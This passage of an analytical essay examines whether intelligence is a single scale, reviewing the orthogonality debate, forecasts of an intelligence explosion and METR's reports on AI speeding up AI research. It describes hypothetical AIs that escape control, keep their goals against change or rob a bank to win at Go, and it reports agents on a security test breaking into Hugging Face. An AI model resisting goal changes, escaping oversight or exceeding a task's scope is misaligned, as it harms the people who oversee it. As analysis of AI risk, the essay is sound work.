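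These replies refute the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but they don't show that AI will be like the cargo ship. A hundred metres of sewing thread is longer than any person but much lighter, so whether it is "larger" depends on whether we care about length or weight. Today's AI systems, which can prove new theorems but miscount coffee mugs, are more like the thread. A reader who commented on the baseball essay also pointed out that everyone knows which skills a centre fielder needs, but there is no agreed list for intelligence.

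Kelly also predicts, independently of his claim about meaning, that machines will exceed people in many dimensions but no single machine will do everything better, because engineering always involves trade-offs. After two hundred years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. This argument is reasonable for machines with a fixed budget, but with a larger budget a developer can often improve everything together, as when GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 on all ten abilities in the checklist described earlier. Software is also easier to combine than machinery. A program that is poor at chess can run a chess program, but a crane joined to a sewing machine would do neither job well.

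If Kelly is right about trade-offs, there may never be a superintelligence by the strictest definitions. The Princeton CITP essay predicts that machines will overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another, with no single date. Chalmers's argument from G and H could still succeed even then, because it requires machines to surpass people only in the capacities it names.

### Is any mind general?

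Chollet's 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* goes further than Kelly, arguing that general intelligence doesn't exist because every mind is specialised for its own situation. Chollet doubts, for example, that a human brain placed in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces a summary in which Chollet adds that a brain is one part of a system that includes the body, other people and culture, and that the environment is currently the bottleneck. If so, improving the brain alone would achieve little.

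Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet had cited the no-free-lunch theorems. Yudkowsky replies that they matter little in a world full of patterns, and that some methods can learn a much wider range of patterns than others. He illustrates this with ways of predicting a series of coin tosses. One rule always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. Laplace's rule of succession learns from experience, and after M heads and N tails it gives heads a chance of

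(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

A person can also notice patterns in the order of the tosses. The table shows the chance of heads that each would give for the next toss.

| Tosses so far | Fixed rule | Laplace's rule | Observant person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 heads and 27 tails, in no pattern | 73% | 73% | About 73% |
| 7 heads and 93 tails, in no pattern | 73% | 8% | About 7% |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeated 33 times | 73% | 34% | Nearly 100% |

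The fixed rule is best if the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, because it starts with the right probability. But Laplace's rule soon catches up, and it does far better with other coins. Laplace's rule is therefore clearly more general, though it doesn't do better on every coin, and a person is more general still. Yudkowsky thinks people are likewise more general than octopuses, without being better at everything. The problem that human minds solve is general enough for people to have walked on the Moon, where none of their ancestors had lived.

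This is a good answer to the claim that generality makes no sense. The ranking depends on which patterns the world contains, but people and machines live in the same world, so the same ranking can apply to both.

Chollet's claim about the environment is harder to answer. He points out that children who grow up without human company never develop normal human abilities. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky argues that this is weaker evidence than it seems. Other people were always present as humans evolved, so there was no selection for brains that could develop without them, just as there was none for visual systems that could develop in the dark. A designer might be able to build a mind that doesn't need such help. Chalmers gives a simpler answer to critics who stress bodies and culture, which is that engineers can give a machine a robot body and have it live among other intelligent systems.

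Both replies show that a machine could get what it needs from its surroundings, but not that those surroundings would improve as quickly as its programs. If experiments, factories or people limit the pace, a machine with twice the design ability may not finish a better successor in half the time. Such a bottleneck slows an explosion but doesn't make it impossible, so Chollet's title is too strong. But the proportionality thesis should be about a machine together with its laboratory, data and colleagues, which are harder to double than a test score.

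### From ability to power

Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, considers it a serious flaw that Bostrom's book treats intelligence as a single number. He expects Bostrom to call this a simplification that keeps the analysis concrete, but thinks that without it there is much less reason to expect a quick jump from human to superhuman machines. He agrees with Yudkowsky that Einstein and the village idiot are close together compared with a man and a mouse, but denies that this means engineers will cross the small gap quickly. Whatever made Einstein exceptional is rare, so scientists know less about it than about the thought processes everyone shares. Davis also argues that a faster machine only saves time, since a machine running at a tenth of the speed can do the same things if its owner waits ten times as long. That is true in principle, but some results are useless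 if they arrive late, such as a weather forecast or a defence against an attack.

Davis's other main objection is that greater intelligence may not bring much greater power. Humans have larger brains than their ancestors and far more control over the world, and Bostrom treats this as a sign of what more intelligence can do. Davis points out that brains grew much more before humans appeared, without any such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare with us as we compare with a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might compare with us more as an elephant does with a mouse. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that Davis was wrong to attribute to Bostrom the claim that intelligence can be infinite or bring omnipotence. The correction is fair, but it doesn't explain why Bostrom's growth equation should be a good guide if intelligence has many dimensions.

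Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address Davis's objection in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say it is not, and accept that more intelligence may not always bring more power. But they write that humans are far ahead of chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either. A machine, they argue, could have its own limitations and still be as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees.

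AGI Friday concedes that an adult human isn't smarter than a chimpanzee in every way, but argues that this stopped mattering at some point. Humans can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, while chimpanzees survive because humans allow them to. So only a few abilities matter to a forecast about who controls the future, and a machine could be worse than people at everything else.

The chimpanzee example is strong evidence that a species can gain enormous power without being better at everything, but weaker evidence that higher individual intelligence was responsible. Herrmann's comparison of young children with chimpanzees suggests that learning from others matters more, and people went to the Moon only after accumulating knowledge for thousands of years. Machines might similarly gain power by copying what they learn and working in large numbers, even if no single machine thought much better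 than a person. Davis's elephant, by contrast, shows that a much bigger brain can bring very little power. Both examples suggest that which abilities improve matters more than how much intelligence increases in total.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped develop the argument in AGI Friday, still disagrees with part of it. He expects even very capable AI systems to do some things that look incredibly dumb and harm their own interests. Such systems may learn to avoid the situations they handle badly, much as people turn on the light when they enter a dark room. But a system that attempts something really big won't be able to avoid them all. He concludes that a disaster would look stranger than the usual picture of a machine that smoothly solves every problem, not that AI is safe.

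Dominance also does little to support the case for an intelligence explosion. A machine that is better than people at everything must be better at designing machines, but that doesn't establish how much better it is, or whether its successor will be an equally large improvement. Forecasts of growth need at least a measure of design ability, even if they don't need a measure of intelligence.

### Two meanings in the argument for AI risk

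Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument that AI could lead to human extinction:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

The second premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. His best-known illustration is a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible.

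Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but that the word "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise, it means general intelligence, like a human's but greater. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a goal that the agent never questions. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of intelligence throughout. They first take both premises to be about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo is already superhuman at pursuing its goal, but it is harmless because it considers nothing beyond the Go board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to consider more than the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order,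 with an army commander, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine able to widen its view like the commander could also ask whether winning at Go is worthwhile. They then take both premises to be about general intelligence. People sometimes reflect on their goals and change them, so a machine that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain should be able to do this too, which makes the second premise doubtful.

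Müller and Cannon imagine an improved Go program called AlphaGo+++. Those who worry about AI risk expect it to work out that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, but not that keeping promises is better than breaking them. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why it would reach the first conclusion but not the second.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider both ideas but might accept only one. Greater intelligence doesn't make anyone more likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program's only goal is to win at Go, "better" by its standards means "leads to more wins", and promises have no value of their own.

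The same reasoning explains why a machine might reflect on its goal and keep it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It can judge the change only by the number of paperclips that would result. Changing its goal would normally lead to fewer, so it keeps the goal it has. Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the new goal, and promise 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. He sees even this as instrumental reasoning, and can't think of any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. On that view, both premises are about the same kind of intelligence.

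Häggström doesn't rely on a single scale of intelligence either. He calls intelligence multidimensional and says that an agent becomes more intelligent if it improves on at least one dimension without getting worse on any other, which is a dominance comparison between the agent and its earlier self.

Häggström assumes in his reply that a machine can have a fixed final goal, and he admits that this makes the reply slightly circular. The assumption would fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and an agent that discovers them has to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström doubts that they are all true. Even if they were, people might not be safe. If the true morality required as much pleasure as possible, a machine that followed it might replace us with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram. He concludes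 that the possibility of objective morality lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, and he puts the risk of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at roughly 10 per cent.

Another reason to question whether an AI would have fixed goals is that people don't seem to have a single final goal, and developers shape AI models through training without writing a goal into them. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea that an AI's goals might change over time and then settle at one of several end points. Its designers would then have less choice than the orthogonality thesis suggests, but still some influence over which end point it reached.

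Häggström's reply works well against the charge that the argument is invalid, but it may be simpler to remove the word "intelligence", as Chalmers did. The first premise could be that AI may become so good at planning, research, hacking and persuasion that people can't control it. The second could be that being good at these things doesn't guarantee acceptable goals. Together these premises still imply a danger, without any word changing its meaning. The argument also doesn't need the much stronger claim that any level of intelligence can go with *any* goals.

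Müller and Cannon could still object that an AI can't be very persuasive without understanding what people value. Davis makes a similar point, and adds that if an AI understands human morality, it is hard to see why making it behave morally would be technically difficult. But an AI could understand a value without sharing it, just as a successful fraudster usually knows very well what his victims consider fair. Whether training can reliably produce machines that both understand human values and act on them depends on the training methods, not on how intelligence is defined. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage, so they disagree with Häggström more about the argument for the danger than about the danger itself.

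### Realists and pluralists

Oldenburg and colleagues argue that many disagreements in AI research come from two views of intelligence that researchers seldom state. Realists think intelligence is a single, universal capacity that every intelligent system has to some degree. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent and environment, with no common measure. Many researchers are in between. For example, someone can believe in a universal capacity and still test each ability separately because nobody yet knows how to measure the whole.

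Realists and pluralists can draw opposite conclusions from the same results. As developers make language models larger and train them on more data, the models improve smoothly on many tasks. Realists see this as progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see it as better performance on the tasks that people chose to test. In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of general intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared claims of progress towards general intelligence to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

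Realists and pluralists also disagree about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Realists tend to think that something new has emerged inside the model. Pluralists suspect that the scoring makes steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If its accuracy on each step rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, its score goes from about 0.1 to 3 to 35 per cent. When a model fails at something, realists usually look for a missing component that engineers can add, while pluralists see a sign that the model works in a fundamentally different way from a person.

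More data could settle parts of this dispute. Researchers can score the individual steps and see whether further training removes a failure. Many of the failures that critics cited in 2023 have since become much rarer, which favours the realists' prediction that engineering would fix them. This is evidence against some pluralist forecasts, but it doesn't refute pluralism, because a pluralist can accept all of these improvements and still deny that they add up to a single capacity.

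According to Oldenburg and colleagues, the two views also lead people to rank risks differently.

| | Realists | Pluralists |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | A superintelligent agent that escapes control | Harm in particular settings, such as biased decisions in criminal justice, lost jobs and misinformation |
| Approach to safety | General methods that should work for any capable system | Separate tests and safeguards for medicine, driving, education and so on |
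| Regulation | Rules based on how capable a system is | Rules based on how people use it |

Oldenburg and colleagues give the European Union's AI Act as an example of the pluralist approach, because it classifies many systems by their use. The Act also has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models, so it regulates by both use and capability.

The table describes real tendencies, but neither column follows from a view about intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the people most worried about superintelligence, deny that intelligence is a simple scalar. Someone could believe in a single universal capacity and still think that machines will remain far below the human level for a century, which would make biased courts and lost jobs the more urgent problem. A pluralist who expected one system to become superhuman at hacking and another at designing viruses would have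 good reason to worry about catastrophe, even if neither system could do anything else.

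## How do forecasts change when abilities are treated separately?

Some recent forecasts first predict when AI will master particular kinds of work, such as writing code or choosing experiments, and then base conclusions about superintelligence on those predictions. They give several dates instead of the single date given in older forecasts, and those dates depend on whether strong abilities can make up for weak ones.

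### Superintelligence measured against people

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional company whose AI systems take over its coding, then its research, and soon become superintelligent. Most of this happens within a few months in 2027. In December 2025 the forecasters released a successor, the *AI Futures Model*, which simulates a three-stage version of this process many times under different assumptions. First, an "automated coder" replaces a company's entire coding staff. Next, AI matches the company's best researcher in "research taste", which is skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Finally, AI does all the research and improves itself.

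The model defines superintelligence by the gaps between people. A superintelligence is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks:

s(superintelligence) − s(best) = 2 × (s(best) − s(median))

Here s is a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. To find an AI's s, the forecasters ask what share of people it would outperform, then read off the matching point on the curve. No real population is large enough for this, so they imagine drawing unlimited numbers of people, for instance from parallel Earths.

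If the best researcher outperforms 999 in every 1,000, they are 3.1 standard deviations above the median. A superintelligent researcher would then be 9.3 above it, a level that about one person in 10²⁰ would reach. If the best researcher is one in a million, the threshold rises to 14.3. The threshold therefore depends heavily on the population chosen. For general superintelligence, the forecasters standardise the population by imagining that everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, had trained for the profession in question.

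This definition compares gaps, as Chalmers's AI++ does, but it applies to each task separately and doesn't use a mouse as a reference point. It shares a weakness with IQ, because its bell curve comes from the conversion to scores rather than from how ability is distributed among people. A machine better than anyone the parallel Earths could ever produce would have no finite score.

The forecast also depends on how much each standard deviation of research taste increases the value of an experiment. Suppose the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median and gets four times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. If every standard deviation multiplies the value by the same factor, a machine at nine standard deviations would get 64 times as much as the median researcher, but if every standard deviation adds the same amount, it would get only ten times as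 much. As with Hsu's ideal genome, two rules that give similar results within the human range can give very different results beyond it.

### How research taste affects the dates

Better taste makes research more productive, which leads to better AI with better taste. But good ideas also become harder to find. Thorstad gives the example of drug research, where a billion dollars produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The AI Futures Model compares the two effects. With Lifland's median estimates, each doubling of software efficiency makes AI's research taste about 19 per cent more productive, but the next doubling needs about 24 per cent more research effort. Progress from taste alone therefore slows down. Each doubling of research speed takes longer than the one before by a factor of

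b = 2^(β/m − 1) = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

where β is the number of times the required effort doubles for each doubling of efficiency, and m is the number of times taste doubles. The table keeps β fixed and varies m.

| Gain in research taste per doubling of efficiency | Length of each doubling of research speed, compared with the one before | Time for five doublings if the first takes a year |
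|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.5 | 12.9 years |
| 19% | 1.2 | 7.5 years |
| 24% | 1.0 | 5 years |
| 57% | 0.7 | 2.8 years |

The last row matches the ratio behind *AI 2027*. In 38 per cent of the newer model's simulations, taste alone makes the doublings speed up, and in 17 per cent they speed up at least as fast as in *AI 2027*. The full model also includes growing computing power and better coding, so it forecasts faster progress than the table shows.

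Nobody has good data on how quickly AI's research taste improves. The forecasters estimated it from how quickly AI has crossed the human range on other measures. They model research taste as a separate ability, but assume that it improves as the others do. The forecasters also say that their step from research ability to general ability is very rough.

The median date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the earlier model to December 2031 in the new one. About two of those five years come from giving early automation a smaller effect, partly because the old model had overlooked diminishing returns. Another year comes from accounting for the computing power that experiments need. The forecasters say these modelling changes affected their views more than new evidence about AI did. By spring 2026 they had moved their dates earlier again.

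### Four abilities and nine groups of people

Comparing AI with people on a single scale is difficult even within the human range. Most people get nearly everything right on some visual puzzles and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. In September 2026, researchers responded by extending the Epoch Capabilities Index to four abilities and adding nine human groups, from average adults to committees of experts. When they fitted a single ability for comparison with people, they left out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

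In outline, the new index predicts a test-taker's score on a benchmark as

score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The four θs are the test-taker's abilities, and the four a's are how much each ability counts on that benchmark. d is the benchmark's difficulty, and c is the score from random guessing, such as 25 per cent on a multiple-choice test with four options per question. σ is an S-shaped curve, as in the original index.

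| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models in six of ten runs | Best models in the other four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, advanced mathematics | Above every human group | Much the same |
| Agentic tasks | Long software and remote-work tasks | Reaching skilled generalists now, committees of experts by mid-2027 | About to pass every human group |
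| Abstract puzzles | ARC puzzles, a visual physics test | Near skilled generalists, reaching experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028 | Still below average adults |
| Older question-answering tests | Tests that earlier models had nearly mastered | No forecast | No forecast |

The question of when AI will overtake people therefore has at least three answers. The first is that it already has on the science axis, where every model since 2023 scores above the human groups. The researchers attribute this more to breadth of recall than to ability to do science. An expert in one branch of chemistry, for example, has forgotten or never learned much of the rest, and on a chemistry test experts scored 43 per cent while the best model scored 81 per cent.

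People may still outperform models on abstract puzzles partly because the models have weaker vision. One of the benchmarks that define this axis uses pictures, and leading models still misread pictures that people find simple. If vision does explain part of the gap, better perception could narrow it without any improvement in reasoning. People also lead on the older question-answering tests, but only because nobody has run the newest models on them.

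These dates rest on sparse data, since only 6 per cent of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without added assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. The researchers got a consistent set by assuming that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. The first assumption builds dominance between human groups into the index, though a chemist might well be no better at puzzles than anyone else.

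Four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mostly by putting them much lower on agentic tasks. Both versions fit the known scores equally well, so choosing between them requires more tests on people. The forecasts also extend recent trends in a straight line, and their 95 per cent ranges are several years wider than the dates in the table imply. The order in which models pass people on the three axes is also uncertain, because the two versions give different estimates of how far models trail people on puzzles.

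### How much research AI already does

Agentic tasks matter most for an intelligence explosion because AI research consists largely of them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well the company's coding agents do its own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimated success rates.

| Research task | Completed without human help |
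|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% in March, 35% in October |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August to October |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25%, August to October |

Success rates for different tasks in the same months differ by more than the overall rate rose between March and October. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so part of the increase could come from better delegation rather than better agents.

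The best outside evidence is the estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

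METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress has doubled, AI help alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions include METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take the conclusion about bottlenecks largely on trust.

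### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

If part of a job runs faster and the rest does not, the slow part soon takes up most of the time. Let p be the share of the original time that goes on the part AI speeds up, and let s be how many times faster that part becomes. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI does 90 per cent of a 100-day project 100 times faster. That part shrinks from 90 days to 0.9, but the rest still takes ten days. The whole project takes 10.9 days, so it is only about nine times faster.

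| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI makes 90 per cent of the work 100 times faster, making that part instant would add little to the overall gain. Extending the same 100-fold speedup to 99 per cent of the work would multiply the overall gain by more than five. When AI's abilities are uneven, progress can therefore stay modest for years and then jump once AI masters the last few tasks, and a forecaster who extrapolates from the modest years will miss the jump.

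As a rough illustration, if agents instantly completed 46 per cent of all research work and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would run 1.85 times as fast. At March's rate of 23 per cent, it would run 1.3 times as fast. The true gain could be lower, because researchers choose what to delegate and have to check the results, or higher, because a failed attempt may still save time.

Thomas Kwa of METR applies similar reasoning to code. If a researcher's other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can increase even their code output only up to a limit. Someone who used to spend half their time coding could at most double the amount of code they write. A company whose code output grows much more than this must also be speeding up other work, or writing code it would not have bothered with before.

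### When a weak ability can hold everything back

The formula assumes that every project needs fixed amounts of each kind of work, and how much a bottleneck matters depends on whether that is true. Suppose research depends equally on coding and experiments, and coding becomes 100 times as productive while the supply of experiments stays the same.

| How coding and experiments combine | Overall gain |
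|---|---|
| Every project needs both in fixed amounts | 2 times |
| More coding can partly replace experiments (output = √(coding × experiments)) | 10 times |
| Either can fully replace the other | 50 times |

The four-ability index assumes something close to the last row, because it adds abilities together and a high one can cancel out a low one. With two equally weighted abilities, a difficulty of zero and no guessing, the predicted score is 50 per cent both for a model at +2 and −2 and for a model at zero on both. If a task required both abilities and the chances multiplied, the first model would score about 11 per cent and the second 25 per cent. The index is therefore a poor guide to work in which one weakness spoils the whole result. The researchers tried a multiplicative version, but the calculation did not converge.

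Computing power for experiments may be the scarcest input in AI research. EconoTimes reports that in OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's compute, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep the coding agents. That researcher values the agents, but apparently not enough to give up half the compute for them.

A project can make up for a shortage of experiments by choosing them better, which is why research taste has such a large effect in the AI Futures Model. It can also switch to research that needs more thinking and fewer experiments. Lifland expects AI projects with vast amounts of labour to do this, which is one reason he thinks superintelligence could follow automated coding sooner than the model predicts.

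Kokotajlo makes a similar argument about weaknesses in the AI itself. AI doesn't learn continually from experience as people do, and it needs far more data. But a developer could collect experience from thousands of deployed agents, regularly update the models' parameters, and let the models keep enormous files of notes. Kokotajlo thinks this might compensate for both weaknesses well enough to automate AI research, and that the automated researchers could then find a proper solution. In that case, AI's self-amplifying ability to do research would repair the abilities that lagged behind it.

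Strong abilities help less if the slow step is a physical experiment or a regulator's decision. They also help less if nobody can tell whether the weak ability has improved, because developers then have no clear signal to train on.

### Work that a program can check

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think the difficulty of checking work is becoming more important. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. When a program can check the work, as with proofs and code, developers can train a model by rewarding its successful attempts. No program can check whether a business strategy is wise or a research question is worth asking.

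Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They expect the speed at which AI changes society to depend more on people and organisations than on capabilities.

METR's results fit their view. Its estimate of doubled progress covers only well-specified tasks, and models did worse on the tests that required more judgement.

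Others expect the gap to close. Kokotajlo says the last ten years have been "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". Mowshowitz points out that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, and that by simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human help, is less than a year away. Cotra's naive extrapolation is that compounding acceleration would bring superintelligence within a year. METR's result was also a larger speed-up than some well-informed people had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

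These extrapolations show what would happen if the acceleration spread from well-specified tasks to the rest of research, but whether it will spread is in dispute. AI's record of overcoming past limitations is better evidence, though many of those limitations were overcome once developers could measure success. A widening gap is also compatible with a sudden acceleration later, when AI masters the last few tasks.

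Forecasts depend heavily on whether AI can learn research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. An AI researcher's choice of experiment eventually produces a measurable result, such as a model that scores higher, so developers could train AI to choose better. But each result takes computing power, and the most valuable research directions may take months to produce results. Research taste is therefore easier to check than a business strategy but much harder to check than a proof. If AI can learn it from a manageable number of experiments, AI research could accelerate a great deal while models remain poor at other open-ended work.

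### Rules for uneven abilities

Dangerous abilities can arrive before general ones. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three months later, in OpenAI's estimates, its agents still needed human help with more than half of the two- to four-hour research tasks.

A rule that applies only to systems above some overall level of intelligence could miss a system that is dangerous because of one ability. Suppose a regulator scores ten abilities out of 100 and restricts any system with an average above 80. A system that scores 95 for hacking and 40 for each of the other nine abilities has an average of 45.5, so the rule would not apply. A separate limit for hacking would cover it.

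The tests also have to allow for human help. Someone planning an attack may need AI for only the one step they can't do themselves, so a weakness that stops a machine acting alone may not stop a person who uses it. But if every step of an attack is necessary, making one step much harder can prevent it, even if AI has made the others easy. A laboratory that sells DNA, for example, can refuse orders for dangerous sequences. This supports Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's view that society's resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. Such measures can work whether or not superintelligence is close.

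One weakness of separate limits is that nobody can set one for a danger they haven't thought of. AI models' scores on most benchmarks rise together, so a jump in a general index is still a useful warning that every specific test needs repeating.

The acceleration threshold in Anthropic's safety policy concerns one ability, speeding up AI research, so it could apply long before any system is better than people at everything. Anthropic said on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected, not on what it had observed from current models.

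The timing of such a judgement can matter as much as the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for voluntary slowdowns by AI companies and mandatory safety rules. Mandatory rules based on research speed would need an outside body with access to internal data, because the public cannot see a company's unreleased models or how much of their development AI carried out.
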